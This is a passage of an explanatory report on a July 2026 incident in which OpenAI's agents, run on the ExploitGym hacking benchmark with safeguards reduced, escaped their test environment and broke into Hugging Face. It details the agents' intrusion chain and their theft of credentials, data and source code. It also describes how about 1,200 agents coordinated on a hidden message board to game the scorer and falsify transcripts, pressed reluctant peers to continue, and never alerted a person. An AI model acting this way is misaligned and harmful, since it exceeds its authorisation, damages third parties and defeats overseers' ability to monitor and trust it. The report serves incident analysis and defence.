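The remedies are equally familiar: updating Langflow, replacing default passwords and keeping database administrator accounts off the internet. There may also be time to stop an attack in progress. Sysdig's Morin put the attack on the production database at about 30 minutes, and the agent generated a lot of detectable activity, including hundreds of scripts and repeated errors. She thinks a company with the right alerts could have intervened before it lost everything. Somebody, or software with permission to act, would have had to respond within that half hour. Roey Eliyahu, head of Salt Security, suggests a much shorter window in ITPro's *'It’s a marker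 of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, saying that the time between the first warning and serious damage is now a matter of seconds.

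## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

A person chose JADEPUFFER's victim and probably supplied the password to its database. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target, found credentials that other people had left in public, and spread through Hugging Face's production systems over a weekend. OpenAI did not realise that the agents were its own until a week after the attack ended.

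Both companies have published detailed accounts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) came out on 27 July and draws on the company's records and on logs it recovered from a server that the agents had used as a base. OpenAI later published a technical report based on records of what its agents wrote and did. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some times and some of the damage. Both give times in UTC.

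### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks supplies a program and a real flaw in it. Dawn Song's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, led the work on ExploitGym, and the test's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's use of it. Early reports often attributed the test to OpenAI, a mistake that Hatagale also made and corrects in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*.

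Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found 198 of them, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. An agent stuck on one of these can still score if it gets hold of the answer, and Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to do that.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and made them less likely to refuse. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that come with OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran later, agents that took ExploitGym with the product's instructions and harness attacked the surrounding infrastructure less than a hundredth as often.

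OpenAI offers this as reassurance about its products. It also raises the question of why the test ran without such instructions. A classifier that blocks hacking would spoil a hacking test, but telling an agent to stay within bounds wouldn't necessarily make it worse at writing exploits.

One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described as OpenAI's most powerful public model at the time. The other, which did most of the damage, has no public name. It is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. In July OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The technical report describes it as a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since "pre-release"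 suggests a planned release.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, had a smaller part, and OpenAI's report does not show it finding its own route into Hugging Face. One of its agents checked some leaked Hugging Face credentials and created a repository with them. Another repeated a method from the research model's attack to run code on a production system, but Hugging Face's permissions stopped it when it tried to read more of the cluster. Others copied small amounts of private data.

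### From OpenAI's test environment to somebody else's server

OpenAI had already had trouble with these tests in late June, when agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator-level control of an internal service that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity overloaded the service, which broke down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

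From 8 July, the agents used a flaw in the rebuilt service, which its maker did not yet know about, to get around the controls that kept them off the internet. OpenAI concedes that some of the earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

On 9 July the agents took over a third-party server running a public copy of CyberGym, an older security test from Berkeley. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had put it online without requiring a login. The agents did not breach Modal's own platform. The server had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal systems, but the agents could run anything on it, and they used it as their base for the rest of the campaign.

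OpenAI and Hugging Face disagree about when this happened. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which follows Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents were running commands with full control of the server at 04:01. OpenAI's list of events puts the first code on the server at 08:30 and full control at 11:34. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate, because the company recovered logs from the server.

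The agents also found a leaked credential for an account on a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name. They used the account until 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack material.

The next day was much quieter, but the agents found their first real opening. An agent searching Hugging Face's public datasets found 14 user credentials in one of them, presumably published by mistake. It confirmed that the credentials gave write access to the accounts, then posted them on an improvised message board where other agents could get them. With them, the agents could upload files to Hugging Face as ordinary users.

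OpenAI's agents had already used leaked Hugging Face credentials at least twice in May. On 13 May an agent used one to look for a file its task required, and on 26 May other agents found six credentials and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack.

### Datasets that made production systems reveal secrets

When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, programs called workers automatically open it on the company's servers so that visitors can see a preview. Anyone with an account, including an intruder, can therefore have Hugging Face's production systems process a file they supply.

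At 04:35 on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Three minutes later a worker processed it. The agent had got the worker to treat an internal file as part of the dataset, so the worker sent back some of its private settings, including credentials for the production environment. The agent had not yet run any code on Hugging Face's systems. Within half an hour, the credentials were on the agents' message board.

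A different kind of malicious dataset made a worker run commands. According to OpenAI, this first succeeded at 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the first secrets leaked. An agent then built a small control program and installed it on other workers, where the program checked for new instructions every five seconds. By OpenAI's count, its agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

Hugging Face could recover a large part of this activity. Its online replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the total as 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day:

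| Date | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Control of the CyberGym server; command and control set up |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance; leaked user credentials found |
| 11 July | 7,677 | First secrets, code on workers, control of clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Private test data, more credentials, internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Source code; Hugging Face cuts access |

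Of the 17,600 actions often cited for the attack on Hugging Face, 4,914, or 28%, came on the two days before the agents got anything out of its production systems. At most about 12,700 therefore took place inside the company, over roughly two and a half days. The count covers only the actions Hugging Face managed to recover, but it shows that the pace rose quickly once the agents had a way in, with 44% of the actions falling on the Saturday.

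### The shared credential

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, groups of machines that a program called Kubernetes manages. A worker is one of many programs running on a cluster and should have very little access to the rest. A cluster administrator can start, stop or inspect anything on it.

The agents began moving from the first position to the second on Saturday evening. At 19:53, according to noze, they used an overly broad permission to start a program that controlled the machine it ran on. They repeated this until they had eleven machines, with programs that came back after being deleted. OpenAI's report confirms full control of "at least one" production machine, so the figure of eleven depends on Hugging Face's account.

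Hatagale reports that they also read a store of secrets holding 136 keys. One key belonged to a tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. The tool reaches the clusters through connectors, each of which needs a credential to prove its identity. Hugging Face had mistakenly used the same credential for several clusters and put its holder in a group with unrestricted administrator rights. Ideally, each cluster would have had its own credential, with only the permissions its connector needed.

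Hugging Face had given the credential broad permissions and shared it across clusters, so a single stolen key gave administrator access to several of them. Either mistake alone would have done limited harm, because a thief would have controlled only one cluster or looked into several without being able to do much there. The agents could steal the key because Hugging Face had also left it readable from a compromised worker. Hatagale writes that the agents gained administrator access to two clusters within one second.

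Most accounts say the agents went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The crucial part may have been faster, since noze dates the use of the shared credential to 22:43, about six and a half hours after the first command ran on a worker. OpenAI puts it around midnight and says the access to that cluster was equivalent to an administrator's but read-only at first. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours seems to include the early hours of Sunday, when agents started privileged programs in two more clusters, showing that they could change things as well as read them.

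noze argues that the faulty setting was worth more to the agents at that moment than every zero-day in the chain. That's fair as a description of Saturday night, but the agents first had to reach a worker from which they could steal the key. A previously unknown flaw had let them out of OpenAI's test environment, and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software had let them into its systems. Once inside, they relied much more on permissions that Hugging Face had granted by mistake. Fixing the dataset software would have kept these agents out by that route, while fixing the credential would have limited how far any intruder could go.

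Hugging Face also calls its weaknesses familiar and says that a capable human could have exploited them, in a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI, by contrast, concludes that its agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments". That description is hard to reconcile with a shared administrator credential that a compromised worker could steal. OpenAI is not a neutral judge either, since a harder target makes its models look more capable.

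Ordinary restrictions stopped the agents where Hugging Face had applied them properly. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that reached a worker could not read the cluster's secrets. Hatagale also reports that the agents issued destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud accounts only as trial runs, which change nothing, and that the accounts' permissions blocked every real change the agents attempted. He interprets the trial runs as deliberate restraint. But the agents also attempted real changes, which shows little restraint, and the permissions are at least part of the reason the accounts were not changed.

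### The internal network and the source code

One of the other stolen keys gave access to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects the company's machines over encrypted links and keeps outsiders away from internal services. The agents had the key by 20:18 on Saturday. About an hour later they used it to add a compromised machine to the network. On Sunday night they added the CyberGym server, an outside machine that could then reach Hugging Face's internal services.

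Hatagale counts 181 enrolments in the network during the campaign. noze instead describes 181 devices that the agents could reach, but other summaries support Hatagale's reading. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, says that safer defaults and a different way of identifying machines could have reduced the risk.

The agents also held a key to Hugging Face's code repositories. Shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday 13 July, they downloaded source code through the VPN. OpenAI says the stolen material included four private repositories. The agents had found both the VPN key and the code key before they used the shared cluster credential, so giving each cluster its own credential would probably not have prevented this theft. Hugging Face would also have had to keep those two keys out of the agents' reach.

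The agents then changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add new code to a project. This caused Hugging Face's automated build system to run and send a signal out to the network. The change was potentially much worse than copying, because malicious code in a published package could have reached the many people who install Hugging Face's software. But the pull request was closed without being merged, and nothing from it went into a release.

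Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access that day. The last action it recovered dates from 14:14.

### What the agents took and what they changed

According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was in five datasets connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. In the wording skybrian quotes, the company says the datasets held solutions to the tests, but in the wording Schneier quotes, it says only that their names and files "suggest a connection". The second wording is safer, because a dataset's title does not prove that it contained the answers the agents needed.

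OpenAI's report gives more detail on how much data the agents took. One agent took a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. Another downloaded a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's private account, using a forged proof of identity made with Hugging Face's own signing material. By 17:28 on Sunday, a copy of the larger file had reached OpenAI's test environment. The agents continued for almost 21 more hours and took the source code during the night.

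The agents collected many credentials for databases, cloud services, the messaging system and code storage, as well as dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also read some records of people's searches in Hugging Face's datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had read an internal database without writing to it, and noze reports that the company's network records rule out bulk copying.

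Some of this material then remained publicly available online. Swarm traces' September investigation, *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, followed chains of shortened links that the agents had used to store and run code. The investigators decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack material from these links, and some pieces contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face already knew about the material and had revoked the credentials in July, but it did not know about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

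Swarm traces also found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack. The company's first disclosure had mentioned only internal datasets and credentials.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its customers' public models or datasets, or with Spaces, its service for hosting applications. Its published packages also matched the versions it expected. However, the agents did upload malicious datasets to the public site through other people's accounts, and at least one agent turned an existing public dataset repository into storage for stolen data. Hugging Face's finding probably covers only the content that customers rely on, which the agents seem to have left alone.

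The two companies' accounts seem to conflict on whether the source code was changed. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of a project). OpenAI says that its agents modified a repository and that the branch was later deleted. Hugging Face may have been describing only what remained after the attack. In both accounts, no altered code reached Hugging Face's customers.

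### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. It considered two possibilities: a hosted model whose guardrails the attacker had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. It also reported the attack to the police. Readers pictured an outside criminal or a foreign state. On 20 July, Axios's coverage still did not name an attacker.

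In fact, OpenAI was running its own model and had removed the safeguards itself. Hugging Face thought the agents were using software built for security research, which was its one good clue.

OpenAI also did not know its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity on the company's research systems, which they traced to ExploitGym. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that afternoon, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the intruder. By then, agents had also broken into part of OpenAI's infrastructure, though the company says those attacks did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face.

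While searching files that the agents had stored on the unnamed service, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

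There are enough matches that the attribution does not depend on OpenAI's account alone, and OpenAI had good reason to hope for a different answer. Outsiders have since checked parts of its account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, though it was working for OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues examined how the agents behaved. Swarm traces provides more independent evidence, because its investigators started from public links and Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own.

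The companies still describe the attacker differently. Hugging Face mostly refers to "the agent", while OpenAI describes agents in separate test runs passing credentials and methods to one another. Hugging Face recovered its logs from a single server that many agents could use, which would explain why they looked like one. OpenAI could see which run each agent belonged to, so its description is more reliable on this point.

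OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". Schneier compared it to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the laboratory, and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

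## How hundreds of agents shared the work

OpenAI gave each agent a separate ExploitGym task and intended it to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. This group included the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Most of what is known about how the agents organised comes from a report by Wijk and two colleagues. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had access to the board's contents and to transcripts that include the reasoning each agent wrote down as it worked. OpenAI could remove non-public details from the report, and many of the counts are estimates made with the help of AI.

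### A request for help

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program it was attacking discarded everything the assigned flaw produced. It noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

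OpenAI's agents had done this before. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI deleted the notes in July when it rebuilt the service. It trains its models to delegate parts of a job to subagents through an official tool, and believes the habit of delegating spread to agents that didn't have the tool. During one training run for the research model, serious cases, such as agents sharing data, became more common.

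In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what the board meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, singles out the May sighting as important.

### Questions, answers and shared credentials

The agents used the board mostly to share information and ideas. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 messages that did this, 19,000 that asked for something, and fewer than 4,000 that coordinated work, for instance by claiming a job or proposing a plan. They sorted messages by their opening labels, which understates the coordination. For example, one assignment they reprint is labelled as a reply.

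The attack on Hugging Face shows how a finding could pass from one agent to the next. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anyone had credentials. An agent found and posted some the next day. It also obtained the first production secrets. Another agent then reproduced its method and published it, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work and joined in. None of them had to repeat the whole search, and the findings remained available when the agents that made them ran out of computing budget.

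Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on. Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one.

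### The coordinator

An agent proves that it has solved an ExploitGym task by submitting a piece of data called a flag. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They avoided relying on this method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because the scorer might find evidence of this in its transcript.

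A method of fooling the scorer would help every agent on the board, so agents with quite different tasks had a reason to cooperate.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and the new agent became a central coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and assigned agents to three approaches: replacing the test programs with easier ones, altering the record of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring itself. The agents assigned to alter the record learned to falsify some of their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of this.

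The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators took over. Agents that received its assignments often split them up and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work passed down from the coordinator in this way. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

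Agents other than the coordinator issued about nine-tenths of the assignments, so the group was less centralised than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a new boss described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The coordinator also did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. It treated the company's systems as a possible source of the ExploitGym test programs, and seems to have dropped the idea when agents found no connection. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker, became one of the attack's main organisers and assigned other agents to separate "lanes".

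### Rules, and how well they worked

The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another's work. A shared resource could have an "owner", and agents could post HOLD, STOP or VETO to prevent an action. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the rules allowed only the owner to write there. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

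Vetoes over conduct sometimes worked too. In a group that was hacking at the time, an agent that had found email credentials asked whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

At other times the rules had little effect. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another complained on the board that a rival group's programs were blocking its queue and that the group had ignored requests to pause. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

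Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. The agents then started signing important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

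An agent working alone could not observe the scorer, which ran only after the agent had submitted its answer and been shut down. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer started. A fault in the program could make the agent fail its task, and the agent would never see the result.

The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents whose budgets were nearly used up. At least a dozen agents offered files and corrections to one volunteer, whose program then revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that had the idea removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk too high.

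Recruiters could be insistent. One told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned, and that its test would save "hundreds". Other experiments failed. After one agent tried to force its machine to restart and never came back, the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Wijk and colleagues describe much of this as altruism towards peers, and they found agents that helped others with no benefit to their own tasks. But the recruiters concentrated on agents that believed they had little chance left of succeeding, and so had little to lose. Whether or not this was altruism, the group obtained information that a lone agent could not have got, however long it ran.

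### Why impossible tasks drew agents in

The agents that used the board were mostly those stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, so a task in that set was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one outside it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models concluded that some tasks were impossible, and that this appears to have motivated the cheating.

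The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% can't be solved with the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Models may have reached the flag in some of these tasks by another route, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method.

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can use. A large budget let an agent probe its surroundings after the permitted methods failed, when a small one would soon have run out. It also gave the agent more time to come across the board, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two effects.

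Training had rewarded such persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the page had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task can't be done might have removed part of the incentive to cheat.

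### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The published accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Hugging Face thought so too, and the summary that Schneier quotes mentions "reference solutions". Wijk and colleagues instead conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

They had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons:

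| Reason for joining, according to Wijk and colleagues | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The sample also leaves out every agent that joined later in the day.

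OpenAI had better evidence than Hugging Face, which could see what the intruder searched for and took, but not why. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, though *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's technical report for quoting almost none of it.

OpenAI's own blog post, published the same day, mostly agrees with the investigators. It says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the scorer would reject it. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "solution". An agent with a flag still lacked an acceptable method of obtaining it, and a published solution could have supplied one. But many agents were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so it made more sense for them to learn about the scorer than to look for one. Others had no clear plan. JAN183411 hoped that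 old logs might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

The investigators' account also helps explain why the attack continued for almost 21 hours after a large file of private test data had reached OpenAI's systems. If the agents had only wanted answers, removing the answers from its systems might have protected Hugging Face. An agent looking for any clue about a scorer has a reason to search much more widely. The effort was wasted, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat.

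### Could somebody build such a group on purpose?

OpenAI predicts that "threat actors will refine and distill offensive agent collectives" and use them against organisations. It calls this a credible near-term threat and expects more sophisticated attacks than the one on Hugging Face. In the heading above the passage, however, OpenAI writes only that attackers "may" do this, and the passage gives no example of a criminal or state group that already has. Axios reports that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter that week warning of a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread AI attacks. Many of the signatories that build AI also sell it for defence, and OpenAI's report recommends using more AI for that purpose.

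The forecast is still plausible. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had already built a framework that handed jobs to Claude subagents, so deliberately built teams of agents are not new. The July case adds evidence that capable agents can organise themselves on a much larger scale, even when their developer tries to keep them apart. Someone who wanted agents to cooperate could give them a reliable communication channel, a common target and a way to verify orders from the start.

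A directed group of agents could also avoid a lot of waste. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the Hugging Face attack, most of the activity on the board was aimed at fooling a check that did not exist. The agents also made little effort to hide from people, but a criminal would probably tell them to hide.

But the case is weak evidence of how effective such a group would be. The agents broke in but did not achieve their purpose in doing so, although OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives. Wijk and colleagues found no general way past the scorer by the end of their study period, and they could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody ran the same number of agents without a message board for comparison.

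The agents also worked in unusually favourable circumstances. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and teamwork, reduced its safeguards and paid for the computing. The published report leaves out the agents' budgets, so outsiders can't estimate what a similar attack would cost a criminal.

The case also does not show whether defenders could stop such a group by removing its leaders. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators could not establish why. Activity then fell sharply, but the loss of many ordinary members and the search's poor results could also explain the drop. The remaining agents still stole Hugging Face's source code the following night.

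## How agent-run intrusions differ from human-run ones

Agents differ from human intruders less in speed than in how long they keep going and how little they lose when an attempt fails. OpenAI's agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 on 11 July and had control of the worker's host machine by 19:53. Three hours and 46 minutes is slow by the standards of ordinary criminals.

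### What the human baselines measure

In 2025, criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes after gaining initial access to move to another system, an interval CrowdStrike (2026) calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

The average covers only financially motivated crime that CrowdStrike can see on its customers' systems. CrowdStrike sends those customers more than 36,000 alerts a year about likely attacks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An intrusion that never reaches a second system has no breakout time, so the average presumably leaves out attackers who got stuck on the first one. CrowdStrike gave no newer average in its August 2026 update. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as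 exploit windows shrink* (2026), that update was the first to include automated attacks, and earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes the usual figure for how long intrusions go undetected. It calls this "dwell time" and counts it in days from the first compromise to detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11, and 122 days for espionage. The figures come from more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's own investigations, so the sample leans towards intrusions serious enough to need outside help. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to long-running cases, often involving network equipment that records little. A change in Mandiant's cases can therefore move the median even if most attackers behave as before.

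Both baselines include some use of AI. CrowdStrike credits AI with helping to shorten breakout times but does not separate its effect from the effects of better scripts or stolen logins. Mandiant found a much bigger acceleration, with an ordinary cause. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group, and the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This happened because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher does not consider breaches in 2025 to have been the direct result of AI.

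Agent-run intrusions do not look unusually fast beside human-run ones. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an intrusion that began on a public server for interactive programming and ended within an hour with the theft of an internal database. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* dates this intrusion to 10 May 2026 and says an agent led everything after the break-in. Some attacks that Anthropic disrupted went from first access to extensive data theft in two to three hours, according to myITforum's *AI-Orchestrated Attacks and the New Reality of Machine-Speed Intrusions* (2026). Snarky Spider, a criminal group that works by telephoning employees, once went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

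The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a criminal with an employee's login often has wide access already, while a Hugging Face worker was supposed to have almost none.

Hugging Face found its intruder quickly. Less than 58 hours passed between the first leak of production secrets and the intruder's last action that Hugging Face recovered, compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. OpenAI took longer to notice the same agents on its own network. They reached the open internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the alert that led staff to them came eleven and a half days later.

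### Five actions a minute

Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, the busiest day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about one every eleven seconds. A person can type short commands at that rate for a while. Claude worked much faster in the 2025 espionage campaign, sending several requests a second at its peak.

The average covers quiet hours as well as busy ones. If the agents did nearly everything in half the day, they worked at about eleven actions a minute during those hours. The average also includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, mainly from the logs of one outside server, according to the summary that Schneier quotes. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their board in the same week, four times the number of recovered actions, so they evidently did a lot that was not in those logs.

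7AI, a security company, guesses that a skilled human tester might take "a handful" of deliberate steps an hour. At five steps an hour each, it would take 64 testers to match the agents' average rate, or 192 working in three shifts. This comparison exaggerates the gap because 7AI was estimating considered decisions, while Hugging Face counted individual actions. Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, nearly three actions per cluster, and a cluster may be closer to what a tester would call a step. If each cluster counts as one step, matching the agents would still take more than 20 testers working at any moment.

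So persistence and parallel work probably mattered more than pace. A commentary in SC Media takes a similar view, stressing how long the attack could continue despite thousands of failures. The operators of the 2025 campaign mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, while OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's clusters on a Saturday night. However, many of OpenAI's agents stopped together early on the Sunday, and any agent stops when its computing budget runs out.

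### Trying again, in many directions

Most of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion achieved nothing. In a passage that skybrian quotes, the company says that the agent switched channels when one was blocked and repeatedly returned to earlier leads. Its temporary working environments started empty, so it rebuilt its tools each time. Many human intruders are persistent too, but they have to decide whether an old lead is worth more of their time.

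When a computer reports an error, an agent can also correct it very quickly, as JADEPUFFER's agent did with its 31-second login repair.

OpenAI's group had many agents, so it could pursue several leads at once. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had a second way of extracting data from Hugging Face's workers by 15:04 on 11 July, and by 15:31 they had also prepared the method that would let them run commands there. Pursuing several leads at once makes detection harder. Hugging Face's security team found that traditional systems are designed for one or two lines of attack at a time, according to notes published by the security company Knostic.

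Agents also bring a wide range of knowledge to each attempt. Within three days, OpenAI's agents moved through dataset software, cluster management, cloud accounts, a VPN and a code repository. A human team could do the same but would probably want several specialists. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* argues that even mid-tier models can test a dozen vulnerabilities, survey a compromised network and work out how to spread. The JADEPUFFER case supports part of this claim, since its agent handled unfamiliar products well, but nobody knows which model it used.

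### Shared discoveries and cheap failures

Human criminals also share discoveries, as the 22-second hand-off shows. They usually do so through a sale or an alliance, and the recipients have to trust the seller. OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their board for any agent to use, 26 minutes after obtaining them.

Later agents could also use what earlier ones had found. On 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a shared software store. They used it to regain administrator access to the store. These agents did not need to keep a hidden program running, because they could make new credentials at any time. A defender therefore has to shut down the agents and also find anything they left that other agents could use.

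Attackers' losses from failed attempts are harder to establish. A human attacker loses hours of work, while an agent uses up tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge. According to myITforum, CrowdStrike found that even fairly simple harnesses had compromised numerous organisations, and that the token budget was often the main constraint. Some attackers avoid paying for tokens altogether. In May 2026, one took over a company's cloud account, unlocked its access to AI models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

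OpenAI has not disclosed what its agents' computing cost. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, reported using roughly $400,000 of AI computing, which OpenAI provided free, to study what the agents had done. If a company had to pay for its own computing, the analysis might cost more than the damage.

CrowdStrike's figures to the end of June 2026 show intrusions rising by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before, even though the new count includes automated attacks. One might expect a much larger increase if attempts now took almost no effort. CrowdStrike attributes the slower growth to attackers putting more effort into fewer, more complex campaigns. However, the period ended before the Hugging Face case, and CrowdStrike's customers may be better protected than the neglected machines on which low-effort attempts succeed.

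### Noise and mistakes

All these attempts leave evidence. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 items that the agents left in public repositories. By contrast, spies who stay in a network for 122 days do as little as possible that a defender might record.

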